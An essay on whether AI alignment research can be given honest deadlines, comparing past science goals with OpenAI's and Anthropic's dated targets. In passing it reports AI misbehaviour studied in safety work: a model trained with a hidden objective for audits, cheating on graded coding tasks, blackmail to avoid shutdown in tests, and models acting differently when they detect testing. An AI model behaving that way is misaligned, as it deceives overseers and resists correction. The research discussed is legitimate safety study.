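Some safety research has an explicit numerical measure of success. A team might try to reduce how often a model flatters its users, or cheats on programming tasks by exploiting how they are graded. However, a better score may not mean a safer model.

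A larger part is what Carlsmith calls empirical alignment research. He thinks it looks like normal science, Kuhn's name for research within a paradigm. Researchers run experiments, argue about what the results mean and use each interpretation to predict the result of the next experiment. Carlsmith compares this with biology, physics and neuroscience, and thinks people have a good record of judging such work because they keep correcting their judgments with experiments and mathematics.

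The rest is conceptual research, such as clarifying what agency is, working out how a future system might go wrong, and designing methods for systems that don't exist yet. Carlsmith also counts Google DeepMind's 2025 overview of its approach to safety as conceptual research. People judge this work by thinking and arguing about it, and in most cases they never learn the answer. Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record in fields like this, such as philosophy and futurism.

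Conceptual work can become empirical over time. In 2018 three groups proposed ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided, such as having AI systems debate each other. These ideas were conceptual when they appeared, but researchers can now test some of them on real models. The same is true of early ideas about deceptive models. A lab in 2018 could hardly have predicted when these tests would become possible, since that depended on how capable models became.

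There is some evidence about how long empirical work takes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built a model with a hidden objective so that teams could practise finding it. They trained it on made-up documents about the flaws of a fictional kind of AI, then trained it to show some of those flaws, and it picked up the others without further training. In a discussion thread on research by Sam Marks, who works on such audits, someone who had helped build the model estimated that it took 8 to 12 person-months, which most people found surprisingly high. The same person guessed that another model of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 person-months.

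That is between about an eighth and three-eighths of the original effort. Roughly 30% of the original time had probably gone into building and checking the method of training on made-up documents, which nobody has to do twice. This explains less than half of the saving, and the rest presumably came from experience and better tools. The figures are weak evidence, since they rest on one person's recollection and one person's guess. But they fit a common pattern in which teams badly underestimate their first attempt and can plan the second. A lab that had promised the first model in four person-months would probably have broken its promise, but it could fairly safely promise a second one if it allowed some margin.

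Another participant in the thread doubted how much researchers can learn from these testbeds. Current models are bad at hiding secret aims, so questioning and provoking them works well to expose those aims, but the participant did not expect this to hold for the systems that worry researchers most. A team could therefore deliver every testbed on time and learn little about detecting deception in more capable models. This objection concerns which interim outputs are worth having, and a company can still schedule them.

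### How leading researchers saw the field in 2025 and 2026

The claim that alignment lacks tests of success was more accurate in 2023 than it is now. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI and now leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He listed several areas where researchers can now measure progress. In one test, an AI agent puts a model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. Leike called this measure very imperfect but the best available. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025.

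Leike also reported a change in his own expectations. Earlier in 2025 he had been nervous enough about deception and cheating in newly trained models to write an internal memo about it, which he said "didn't age well". Simple fixes turned out to be very effective. After Anthropic added some targeted training, its models almost stopped doing things in its tests like blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown. Leike was leading a large part of this research and was still too pessimistic about its next few months, which is a reason to treat experts' dates only as estimates.

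The same essay supports the sceptics about the harder part of the problem. Leike wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because they could read and understand what their models produced. Once models do things that people can't follow, he expected that many current methods would no longer work the same way. His team had spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision on hard tasks without clear right answers, but it made little progress and did not really know why. About a year and a half before mid-2027, the deadline he had set when he spoke to Filan, he called the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem and offered no new date.

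He did not think people had to solve it directly. He planned to build a model that was as good as human researchers at alignment research and trustworthy enough to be left to do it, and he thought such a model was in sight. OpenAI had described much the same first step in 2023.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, was more worried. In November 2025 he published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for his colleagues. He considered most current models fairly well aligned, but thought researchers had not yet met the difficulties that made people expect alignment to be hard. He used his colleague Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment might be, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famously difficult problem in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thought the evidence had not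 ruled out alignment being as hard as Apollo, and he saw some chance that it was close to P versus NP.

An estimate of difficulty that ranges from a steam engine to a great unsolved problem doesn't yield a schedule. The width of that range also helps explain why the evidence so far settles so little. At the start of 2024, Hubinger put a 20–25% chance on catastrophe from training models heavily on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which he thought might reward them for gathering power and pretending to be aligned. Nearly two years later, he said that researchers had not really met this problem yet, because developers had done little such training. By contrast, he could lower his estimate for misalignment that arises when a model learns to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%, because developers had scaled up that training a great deal without trouble.

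So some of the uncertainty comes from waiting for the systems in question to exist. Hubinger wanted to shorten the wait by deliberately building models with the problem, as the hidden-objective team had done. He thought this was probably just becoming possible for long tasks.

Researchers elsewhere were just as divided. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) collected several of their views. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research organisation Redwood Research, said basic methods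 for supervising stronger systems had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would break down once models were far beyond human ability.

When one expert resigns because they think the job is nearly done and another says the hard part hasn't started, the field lacks a shared test for the final outcome. The argument's first premise is still true to that extent, but it no longer holds for much of the daily work.

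### Do you need to know the steps?

The premise that an honest date requires known steps would rule out dated outcomes in the most mature sciences too. Kuhn's example is the motion of the moon. Eighteenth-century scientists had good reason to trust Newton's laws and agreed on the test, which was to derive the motion that astronomers observed. They kept failing, and some proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750 one of them worked out how to apply the existing laws successfully, but nobody could have listed the steps in 1740.

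Kuhn argued that in normal science, researchers can often anticipate the answer in great detail, while the way to reach it remains very much in doubt. A paradigm gives them confidence that a solution exists but doesn't let them predict when they will find it. Even if alignment acquired a paradigm tomorrow, a company couldn't promise a breakthrough by a certain day.

The person who estimated that another testbed would take 1.5 to 3 person-months didn't need a list of steps either, because they could compare it with the first one. Nobody has yet supervised a superhuman system, so the argument's premise is close to true for that problem.

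The conclusion also treats guessing as nearly as bad as pretending. A guess misleads people only if the speaker presents it as more than a guess.

### Which deliverables the argument rules out

The argument succeeds against a firm commitment to solve alignment by any date for systems that people can't supervise. It also succeeds against promising a particular conceptual advance, such as a satisfactory theory of agency by 2028, and against any detailed roadmap whose later stages depend on such an advance. A company that promises dates like these is claiming knowledge that nobody has. It can still name a year as a goal or a forecast if it explains how little basis it has for choosing that year.

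A new empirical tool is harder to schedule. A lab might want the first model organism for long real-world tasks, or a detector that works on a type of model it has not trained yet. Researchers can judge whether such a tool works, but the first attempt may take several times longer than anyone expects. A public goal with a generous margin is therefore better than a promise, and the lab should say which future model the work depends on.

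The argument does not apply to work that needs no new concept. A lab can say when it will build another testbed of a familiar kind, repeat an audit on its next model, try to replicate a published experiment, or write up an abandoned approach. It can also say when it will provide staff and computing power.

A lab doing conceptual work can't promise that its theory of good behaviour will be right by June, but it can promise to publish by then what it currently means by "aligned", which dangers it is working on and what evidence would change its mind. An immature field arguably needs such statements more than a mature one. Kuhn observed that before a field has a paradigm, progress is very hard to see except from inside one of the schools. People outside a lab likewise can't judge what it has achieved unless it tells them its assumptions.

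## What happened when other sciences were given dates

Governments have set deadlines for research in other fields, and the results are a partial check on whether young sciences can be scheduled. In the United States, officials spoke of an AIDS vaccine within about two years and an end to death from cancer by 2015, and neither happened. The Human Genome Project and the Apollo Moon landings finished on time.

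### An AIDS vaccine ready for testing

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, a virus they called HTLV-III and later renamed HIV. The scientists could also grow the virus in bulk and detect infection in blood. Heckler hoped to have a blood test widely available within about six months, and a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years" (statement reproduced in McGinnis, 1984).

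Heckler had only expressed a hope about when testing would start. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a paper released the same day, stated more firmly that a vaccine would be ready for clinical testing within two years and that the discovery would lead to an effective one. Later retellings were less precise. In the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words*, Heckler hopes that a vaccine "could be produced within two years".

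The blood test took about ten months instead of six, and the Food and Drug Administration licensed it in March 1985. The first safety trial of a vaccine in people began in 1987, according to *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research*, a 2025 review. That was only about a year late, so Heckler's forecast, as she worded it, was not a bad one. But more than forty years after the announcement, no health authority has licensed an HIV vaccine. The first two large trials of whether a vaccine prevented infection, one with about 5,400 volunteers in North America and Europe and the other in Thailand, ended around 2003. *Progress and Recent Developments in HIV Vaccine Research* reports that in both trials, vaccinated people became infected at essentially the same rate as people on placebo.

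In 1984 the researchers knew what caused AIDS but didn't know what would protect anyone from it. Most vaccines against viruses imitate the immunity that people acquire by recovering from an infection. *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?* explains that this failed for HIV because the body's response to the virus doesn't prevent reinfection, so vaccine researchers have had to look for a response that natural infection doesn't produce. The virus's genetic sequence can also differ by as much as 15% within a subtype and up to 40% between subtypes, according to *Nucleic Acid Vaccines Encoding Proteins and Virus-like Particles for HIV Prevention*.

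The optimism was understandable at the time. Researchers were close to a hepatitis B vaccine, licensed in 1986, that used one of the virus's surface proteins made in yeast. As *Major Scientific Hurdles in HIV Vaccine Development* recounts, early HIV researchers copied the approach with proteins from HIV's outer envelope.

### Cancer by 2015

On 11 February 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), told its advisory board that he had set a "challenge goal" of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. He announced it unexpectedly in the middle of his remarks, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003). Two weeks later the physician Samuel Epstein, a longstanding critic of the institute, called the goal "irresponsible and unrealistic" in the Cancer Prevention Coalition's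 *National Cancer Institute Leadership Is out of Touch with Reality* (2003).

In *2015*, an interview published by the institute, Miller (2003) asked the director, von Eschenbach, why he thought the 2015 goal was feasible. He said the goal was to eliminate some cancers and control the rest, so that people would live with them as they do with diabetes. He thought a cure for cancer was unlikely by then. He based the date on the exponential growth of knowledge, which he compared to a penny that doubles every day and is worth over $5 million by day 30. He also pointed out that the number of published papers on cancer had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million.

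Growth in the number of papers is a poor basis for a date, because papers are interim outputs and a tenfold increase in them doesn't imply a tenfold fall in deaths. The director's other figures suggested a slower pace: 100 new cancer drugs were in the last stage of trials, but only a handful of drugs won approval each year. He also spoke of a "challenge goal", which is a target, but in the same interview he said "We can do this by 2015", which many patients would have taken as a forecast from the person best placed to make one.

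The National Cancer Institute set its goal of ending cancer deaths by 2015 before it had published a strategy for reaching it. The strategy came out in 2006, a quarter of the way to the deadline, as Oncology News International's *NCI Outlines Strategies to End Ca Death by 2015* reported. In January of that year, the institute's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, said in its *A Glimpse of Things to Come* that the goal had carried a commitment to "accelerate the pace of progress", which nobody could check. By March he was saying goodbye to the staff, nine years before the deadline.

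More than 500,000 Americans a year were dying of cancer when he set the goal, and nearly 600,000 died of it in 2015. But the population had grown and aged, and the age-adjusted death rate had fallen considerably, so the decade was a good one for cancer research. An institute that had promised a specific reduction in that rate could have reported a success.

### The genome project's five-year plans

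In April 1990 the two American agencies that funded the Human Genome Project, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, published their goals for its first five years in *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance*. The project aimed to determine the sequence of the roughly three billion chemical "letters", or bases, in human DNA, which the agencies expected to take about 15 years at $200 million a year. For the first five years they scheduled maps of landmarks along the chromosomes, a sequencing cost of 50 cents per base, and ten million bases of human DNA sequenced as a by-product of developing the technology, but not the full sequence. The agencies would review the goals every year.

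The U.S. Human Genome Project replaced its plan after three years because mapping had gone faster than expected. Collins and Galas (1993), in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, set a target of sequencing 50 million bases a year by 1998 and 80 million in total by then. Labs could not yet sequence fast enough to finish the genome, and Collins and Galas thought finishing by 2005 would take an extra $100 million a year for technology. In 1993 the project received $170.6 million against an estimated need of $218.9 million. They also called the goal of supporting 600 trainees a year "unattainable", because too few places could train people across the disciplines involved, and dropped the number.

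The trainee target was an input, but the agencies could not meet it alone, because Congress set the budget and universities had to build the training programmes. An AI developer depends less on others, though it can also run short of people with the right skills.

By October 1998 the project had sequenced 180 million bases of human DNA and 111 million from other organisms, together more than three times the 1993 target. It could produce 90 million a year, but only about 6% of the human sequence was complete. The third plan nevertheless moved the finish forward by two years, to the end of 2003, and added a goal of a rough "working draft" covering at least 90% of the genome by the end of 2001. In a document for grant applicants, the National Human Genome Research Institute called the 2003 date "highly ambitious, even audacious" (NHGRI 1998). Two private ventures had just announced that they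 would also sequence much of the genome, which may have encouraged the project to set the earlier date.

According to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals*, the project finished in April 2003.

| Goal in the 1998 plan | What the project achieved |
|---|---|
| Working draft by the end of 2001 | Rough draft in June 2000, published in February 2001 |
| Capacity of 500 million bases a year, at no more than 25 cents each | More than 1,400 million a year at under 9 cents each, by November 2002 |
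| 100,000 mapped single-letter differences between people | 3.7 million by February 2003 |
| Complete human sequence by the end of 2003 | 99% of the gene-containing part, to 99.99% accuracy, in April 2003 |

The last row depends on what "complete" means. In a note to the 1998 goal, NHGRI defined the finished sequence as the part that existing technology could stably copy and sequence, and warned that highly repetitive regions, such as the centres of chromosomes, might not be finished by 2003. Readers of the press coverage probably missed the note, but scientists could see in advance what the project would leave out. In 2022 another group of researchers published most of the missing 8% or so. The Department of Energy's final table gives the goal as 95% of the gene-containing part, a figure that isn't in the 1998 statement of the sequencing goal, so the agencies had made the test more precise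 later.

Outsiders could also measure the project's progress themselves, because its sequencing centres had agreed to put new stretches of sequence into public databases within 24 hours.

### Apollo and two years of slack

On 25 May 1961, three weeks after the first American spaceflight, which lasted fifteen minutes, President Kennedy announced the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA had already been preparing for a landing, although this looks like the boldest of the four promises. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme's spacecraft, describes how NASA's managers asked a committee in January 1961 to estimate the cost and schedule of a landing that no president had yet approved. Logsdon writes in *Planning for a Lunar Journey* that the mission was not invented over a weekend in May, and that earlier planning allowed NASA to tell Kennedy that a landing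 was technologically feasible by 1967, given approval and enough money.

A few months earlier, a panel of President Eisenhower's science advisers had concluded that a moon landing could not happen until after 1975. Even with the physics settled, informed estimates differed by at least eight years, in large part because the experts assumed different budgets.

NASA's leaders recommended against committing to 1967. James Webb, the agency's head, knew how often space projects ran late and suggested promising the end of the decade, which gave engineers two more years to deal with problems. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*, a copy of an agency history, says the White House accepted his suggestion. Webb also stretched the first cost estimate of about $20 billion as far as he could, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

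In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA didn't fly a crew in an Apollo spacecraft until October 1968. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, about five months before Kennedy's deadline. If Kennedy had promised the engineers' date instead, Apollo would be remembered as a late programme.

### What separated the successes from the failures

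The successful programmes, unlike the others, started with a method that worked. In 1990 laboratories could already sequence DNA, slowly and at great expense, and in 1961 engineers could already put objects into orbit. The remaining work was to do these things faster, more cheaply or on a larger scale. In 1984 nobody knew of an immune response that protected people from HIV, and in 2003 nobody had a general way to stop cancers from killing people.

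This test is easier to apply in hindsight. A vaccine researcher in 1984 could have said in good faith that the method was known, since it had just worked for hepatitis B. A more useful question would have been whether anyone had seen anything work against HIV, even once and crudely. No one had, because no patient was known to have recovered.

Countable progress also helped, but only when each unit counted was part of the final result. Each base the genome project sequenced was part of the finished genome, so in 1998 anyone could divide the number left by the yearly rate and see how much the rate had to rise. Cancer deaths are among the most carefully counted events in medicine, but the NCI could learn little from the count about how much research remained. Similarly, researchers may learn something from each failed vaccine trial, but the number of failed trials doesn't show how close they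 are to a vaccine.

Because the genome project revised its targets publicly, the agencies had a record of targets hit and missed, including the one for trainees, when they announced the 2003 date. The revisions didn't make the project succeed, and publishing new targets is easier when a project is ahead of schedule. Von Eschenbach had twelve years to make his goal measurable, but in the three he stayed it only became vaguer. Apollo's date never moved because NASA had allowed for delays before Kennedy announced it.

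Four famous cases can't show how often dated research promises are kept. People remember Apollo because it worked and the cancer goal because it missed by so much, but they forget the ordinary target that slipped by eighteen months. Someone could pick four other cases to argue that dates are useless, or that they are all a field needs. A fair test would list every dated target a funder set over some period, without looking at the results, and then score them all. The genome project's plans come closest to this, since the agencies published dozens of goals together, but they cover only one well-funded project with a subject unusually suited to scheduling.

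### Deadlines and the people who work under them

A date may also change which problems researchers choose. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. He later wrote that without strong data in the time allowed, his funding would have ended abruptly. The method worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

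Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story and ask how many researchers in his position choose safer projects instead. They compared two ways of funding biology in the United States. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project with deliverables set in advance, and renewal is unforgiving of failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appoints scientists for about five years and usually renews them at least once. It lets them change projects when one isn't working, and if it ends an appointment, it keeps funding the scientist for two more years.

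HHMI picks exceptional scientists, so Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They dropped those with no reasonable counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's work changed after the appointments.

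In the study's preferred estimate, HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, and they moved further from their previous topics. This pattern suggests that they made bolder choices, since simply picking better scientists wouldn't obviously lead to more failures as well.

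The evidence isn't conclusive. The HHMI scientists had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than the others. Azoulay and colleagues say they can't rule out that the selection panels were good at spotting people who were about to branch out anyway. They also warn against reading the results as a critique of the NIH, because nobody knows whether the HHMI model would work for less exceptional scientists. And citations measure influence on other researchers, not whether a method is reliable.

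The two groups' output was similar for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. This is a problem for anyone who wants yearly proof of progress, because a reviewer who judged the scientists on their papers at the end of year two would have seen no benefit from the extra freedom.

Companies may behave similarly. Azoulay and colleagues cite Lerner and Wulf, who found that firms whose heads of research had more long-term pay produced patents that were cited more heavily, while short-term bonuses made no difference.

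The comparison rests on a theory of Manso's. Trying something new usually produces worse results at first than repeating what works, so someone who is paid or dismissed on early results will repeat what works. The best contract for exploration tolerates early failure and rewards late success. It also gives good feedback, so that people abandon dead ends sooner. Florian Ederer and Manso tested this in a laboratory, where participants ran a simulated lemonade stand. They could keep to a plan that made a reasonable profit or experiment with other locations and recipes. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of all their profits, and some a share of only the profits from the later rounds. The last group explored more and was more likely to find a better strategy. In another version, the threat of early dismissal reduced exploration, and a guaranteed payment on dismissal lessened that effect.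 Running a simulated lemonade stand is very different from doing scientific research, but participants were assigned to contracts at random, which avoids the worry that HHMI had picked people who were bound to do well.

HHMI's example does not favour work without dates, because its scientists knew when their reviews would fall. At each review they had to submit their five best papers and a plan for the next five years, then defend them before an outside panel. About 15% lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of those remaining lost it at the second. A scientist's achievements strongly affected the outcome of the second review but not of the first. The institute fixed the dates but was lenient about what scientists had to produce by then.

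The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which funds risky energy technology for the US government, treats a missed date as a prompt for a decision rather than a broken promise. Its staff agree technical milestones with each team at the start, such as a battery cell that reaches a given energy density by a given month, and check progress regularly. If a team misses a milestone, the programme director can rewrite it, change the budget or end the project. This seems sensible for expensive work with several competing approaches, though the agency's practice doesn't by itself show that projects managed this way do better than others.

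It can also be reconciled with Manso's theory, in which the threat of early termination discourages people from trying new ideas, if the funder ends the project but keeps the people. A team that will still have its jobs and computers next year can safely report that its approach has failed. If the milestone also decides the team's future, the team has a strong reason to choose an easy one.

### What carries over to AI safety

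Some safety work, such as building another testbed of a familiar kind, resembles genome sequencing. A lab could publish a yearly rate for such work and revise it, as the genome project did, and say beforehand which difficult cases its definition of "finished" leaves out. A method for supervising systems far more capable than people is closer to the HIV vaccine, because nobody has seen one work, and success on weaker models could mislead researchers as hepatitis B misled the vaccine researchers. Unlike DNA, HIV also changes in response to what attacks it, and a capable model might similarly behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

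Webb's advice applies less well to AI safety than it seems to. If a lab's researchers think a method will take two years, promising it in four is more honest. But in the historical cases, a late result was still worth having. If Apollo had landed in 1971, the United States would have lost some prestige, and a genome finished in 2005 would have been just as useful to biologists from then on. Some safety results, however, are needed before a particular capability arrives. A reliable test for deception is worth much less if it comes a year after companies have deployed models that can deceive their users undetected. Adding slack to the schedule makes the promise easier to keep, but it doesn't delay the capability.

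So a safety date needs to come with an estimate of when the danger will arrive. Suppose a lab thinks it has a 60% chance of having a detection method by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that models which need it will exist by then. If the two are independent, there is a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) that at the end of 2028 the models exist and the method doesn't. They probably aren't independent, since more capable models could also speed up the research, as OpenAI hoped in 2023. That would lower the 20% if the models help with safety early enough. If the lab publishes only the 60%, it leaves out the chance of having the models without the method, which is the number people outside the lab most need.

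The same problem limits the HHMI study's usefulness here. Its scientists needed four or five years to pull ahead, and a developer that expects dangerous capabilities in two or three can't give all its safety researchers that long. It could still protect a few of them from short-term targets, in case those capabilities take longer than expected, while the rest work on methods that could be ready sooner.

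A developer has one option that NASA and the vaccine researchers lacked, because it builds the thing that creates the deadline. It can say that it won't train or release a certain kind of model until the method exists. If the discovery then comes late, no one is exposed to that developer's model in the meantime, although a rival may build the same model anyway, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its own pause commitment.

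## Research targets that AI companies have dated

AI companies also set dates for their own open-ended research, so critics of undated safety pledges don't have to rely on Apollo or the Human Genome Project as examples. OpenAI has named the month by which it wants a machine to do a researcher's job, so a developer that calls safety research too unpredictable to schedule should explain why it is different.

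### An automated intern by September 2026

In a livestream on 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced two target dates for automating its own research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that by September 2026 the company planned to have AI research interns that could meaningfully speed up its human researchers. By March 2028 it wanted a fully automated AI researcher that could deliver larger projects on its own. He said that OpenAI already planned its work around these internal goals, and that sharing them was unusual.

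Both presenters hedged the goals. Pachocki said OpenAI "may be quite wrong" about the dates. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called them plausible, the word Anthropic also used for its forecast about early 2027, and admitted that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces the post in which Altman summed up the livestream a day later. He wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips used for AI). He added that "We may totally fail at this goal", but that the possible impact was large enough that the public should know about it.

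Altman also told viewers that setting a date for an automated researcher, and defining what that means, was more useful than looking for a definition of artificial general intelligence that would satisfy everyone. But OpenAI was slow to define the intern. In the presentation, Pachocki said that the intern would use a lot of computing power to speed up researchers, but he didn't say how long a task it could handle or how often it would succeed. The target was a little firmer by March 2026, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an intern that could handle tasks that take a person a few days.

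On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". *Research acceleration* (2026), published by OpenAI, defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with some independence. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them, at OpenAI's customer prices. The research organisation got 3.1 working days from agents for every working day of human labour. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot. Heavy use suggests that researchers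 find the agents worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much research gets done, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

The success rates bear more directly on the claim. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easy and harder tasks. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. Those tasks are also shorter than the few days in the definition.

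None of this refutes the claim. Human interns need help too, and the definition allows for human direction. But the definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much help an intern may need, so it is hard to say what result would have missed the target. Gear Live's critical report *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) noted that OpenAI had chosen the target, defined it, measured it and judged the result itself. OpenAI could have made the claim much stronger by fixing a set of tasks, a pass rate and a maximum number of interventions in October 2025, and by asking someone outside the company to run the test. It describes its measurements as "still preliminary" and says it published them partly to help the field agree on standards.

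The episode is good evidence that OpenAI is willing to set dates for open-ended research, but weak evidence that it can predict when such research will succeed, because a loosely defined goal is easier to hit.

That same weekend, Pachocki published an essay on the dangers of faster AI progress. The essay, which Kahn (2026) reported on in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, expressed his hope that companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI systems that improve themselves without human researchers, and that it could not assume alignment would keep pace. It repeated its date for the automated researcher but gave no date for the alignment work that would make such a system safe to use.

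### Why the Superalignment team chose four years

OpenAI did once put a date on that kind of work, when it launched the Superalignment team in July 2023 and aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. Leike told Filan that the team wanted a very ambitious goal that felt achievable and whose results would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. So the date came partly from a guess about when people would need the answer and partly from a view of how long the research would take.

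Leike worked backwards from mid-2027 and allowed about two years for the research questions. He wanted most of the work after that to be engineering.

He expected the date to depend on the pace of AI progress. His team had tried to use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for alignment research, but it wasn't clever enough to help much. If models improved slowly, the project would take longer, but "for the best reasons", since the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive in under four years, the team would have to change its plan.

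Leike also put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. He gave no odds for doing so by OpenAI's deadline. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the goal a 15% chance, and Leike pointed out that the market was about success within four years, which could be much harder. Both numbers could be right, because a plan may well work eventually and still be very unlikely to work by 2027. But anyone who remembered OpenAI's deadline could easily have taken the 85% as the chance of meeting it.

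Leike was optimistic partly because he gave the team an easier job than the announcement suggested. In Wiblin's *Jan Leike on OpenAI’s massive push to make superintelligence safe* (2023), he said that he didn't know how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. He said people only had to align the next generation of models, which could then help to align the generation after that. He thought a small, dedicated team could make a lot of progress in "a year or four", a much looser timeframe than mid-2027.

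The team lasted about ten months, until Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and the company disbanded it. The mid-2027 deadline hasn't passed, but people can already compare Leike's markers with events. He wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, assuming that models were capable enough by then. OpenAI claimed to have built its research intern only a few months later, so that assumption looks fairly good. However, Leike had told Wiblin that building a capable researcher wasn't his team's job, because he expected someone to do it anyway. The team's job was to make such a system trustworthy enough for people to rely on its alignment research. OpenAI's intern doesn't meet that standard, because it needs correcting on half of its longer tasks and the company says it can't count on alignment keeping up.

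Leike had said that OpenAI's team would have to tell the public if it fell short. He now works for a competitor, and the team has been disbanded, so the team can no longer report on its results. The duty still falls on OpenAI, which set the goal in its own name, but a company that sets a date for a research goal should say which office will report on it if the researchers leave.

### Most model problems by 2027

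In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to get to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI models that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users get around a model's refusals.

Amodei also said in the essay that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He may have meant the 2027 goal as a lower bar, since it covers only most problems, or as a target that Anthropic would probably miss. He didn't say which, and he gave no odds for 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* used the longer estimate and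 warned policymakers of a gap, because some experts expect AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. A reader who had seen only Anthropic's 2027 goal would have expected little gap.

Amodei's history of the field shows how hard it is to choose such a date. When Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, they found that most individual neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas, which held them up for a while. Then they and others discovered that a technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, could find combinations of neurons that stood for a single recognisable idea, such as hedging or hesitation. Researchers writing a plan in 2021 could hardly have predicted when that would happen.

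With this method, the researchers could count their progress. They found more than 30 million of these combinations, called features, in one medium-sized commercial model. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case they had found about 3% at most.

The number of features is still a poor test of the 2027 goal, which is about finding faults. To say that a tool finds most of a model's faults, you need to know how many there are, and nobody has a list of the faults that people have missed. Researchers can get around this by planting faults, as Anthropic's researchers did with their hidden-objective model. Amodei wrote that multiple teams found the planted fault in one such exercise, some with help from interpretability tools. Anthropic could plant a hundred faults and publish how many its interpretability tools found. Planted faults may be easier to spot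 than ones that arise by accident in training, but outsiders would have a score to judge.

By late 2026 Anthropic was making more use of interpretability, but what it had publicly reported fell well short of the goal. Its roadmap sets a related goal for checking the alignment of new models, with "moderate confidence" in the parts that rely on interpretability and high confidence in the rest. Anthropic warned that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time before its release. On 19 October 2026 it reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment. In 2025 Amodei had written that the company was only beginning to experiment with such uses, so this is progress if Anthropic's account is right. But an assessment can depend heavily on a tool that still misses most problems. Anthropic has until the end of 2027 on a generous reading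 of "by 2027", or until New Year's Day on a strict one.

Some researchers doubt that Anthropic's interpretability target is the right one. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for treating interpretability as one useful layer of protection among several, including decoy situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. If that's right, Anthropic would do better to set a date for testing the methods together, since a tool that catches a third of all faults may be very valuable if the other methods miss that third.

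### Why capability research might be easier to date

Pachocki also discussed safety in the October 2025 livestream. He said the most important long-term question was value alignment, meaning what an AI system fundamentally cares about, and that it was "definitely not solved yet". He said a promising way to study it is to avoid training a model's written reasoning to look good, so that people can read it for signs of trouble. He had given dates for two capability goals a few minutes earlier, but he gave none for value alignment.

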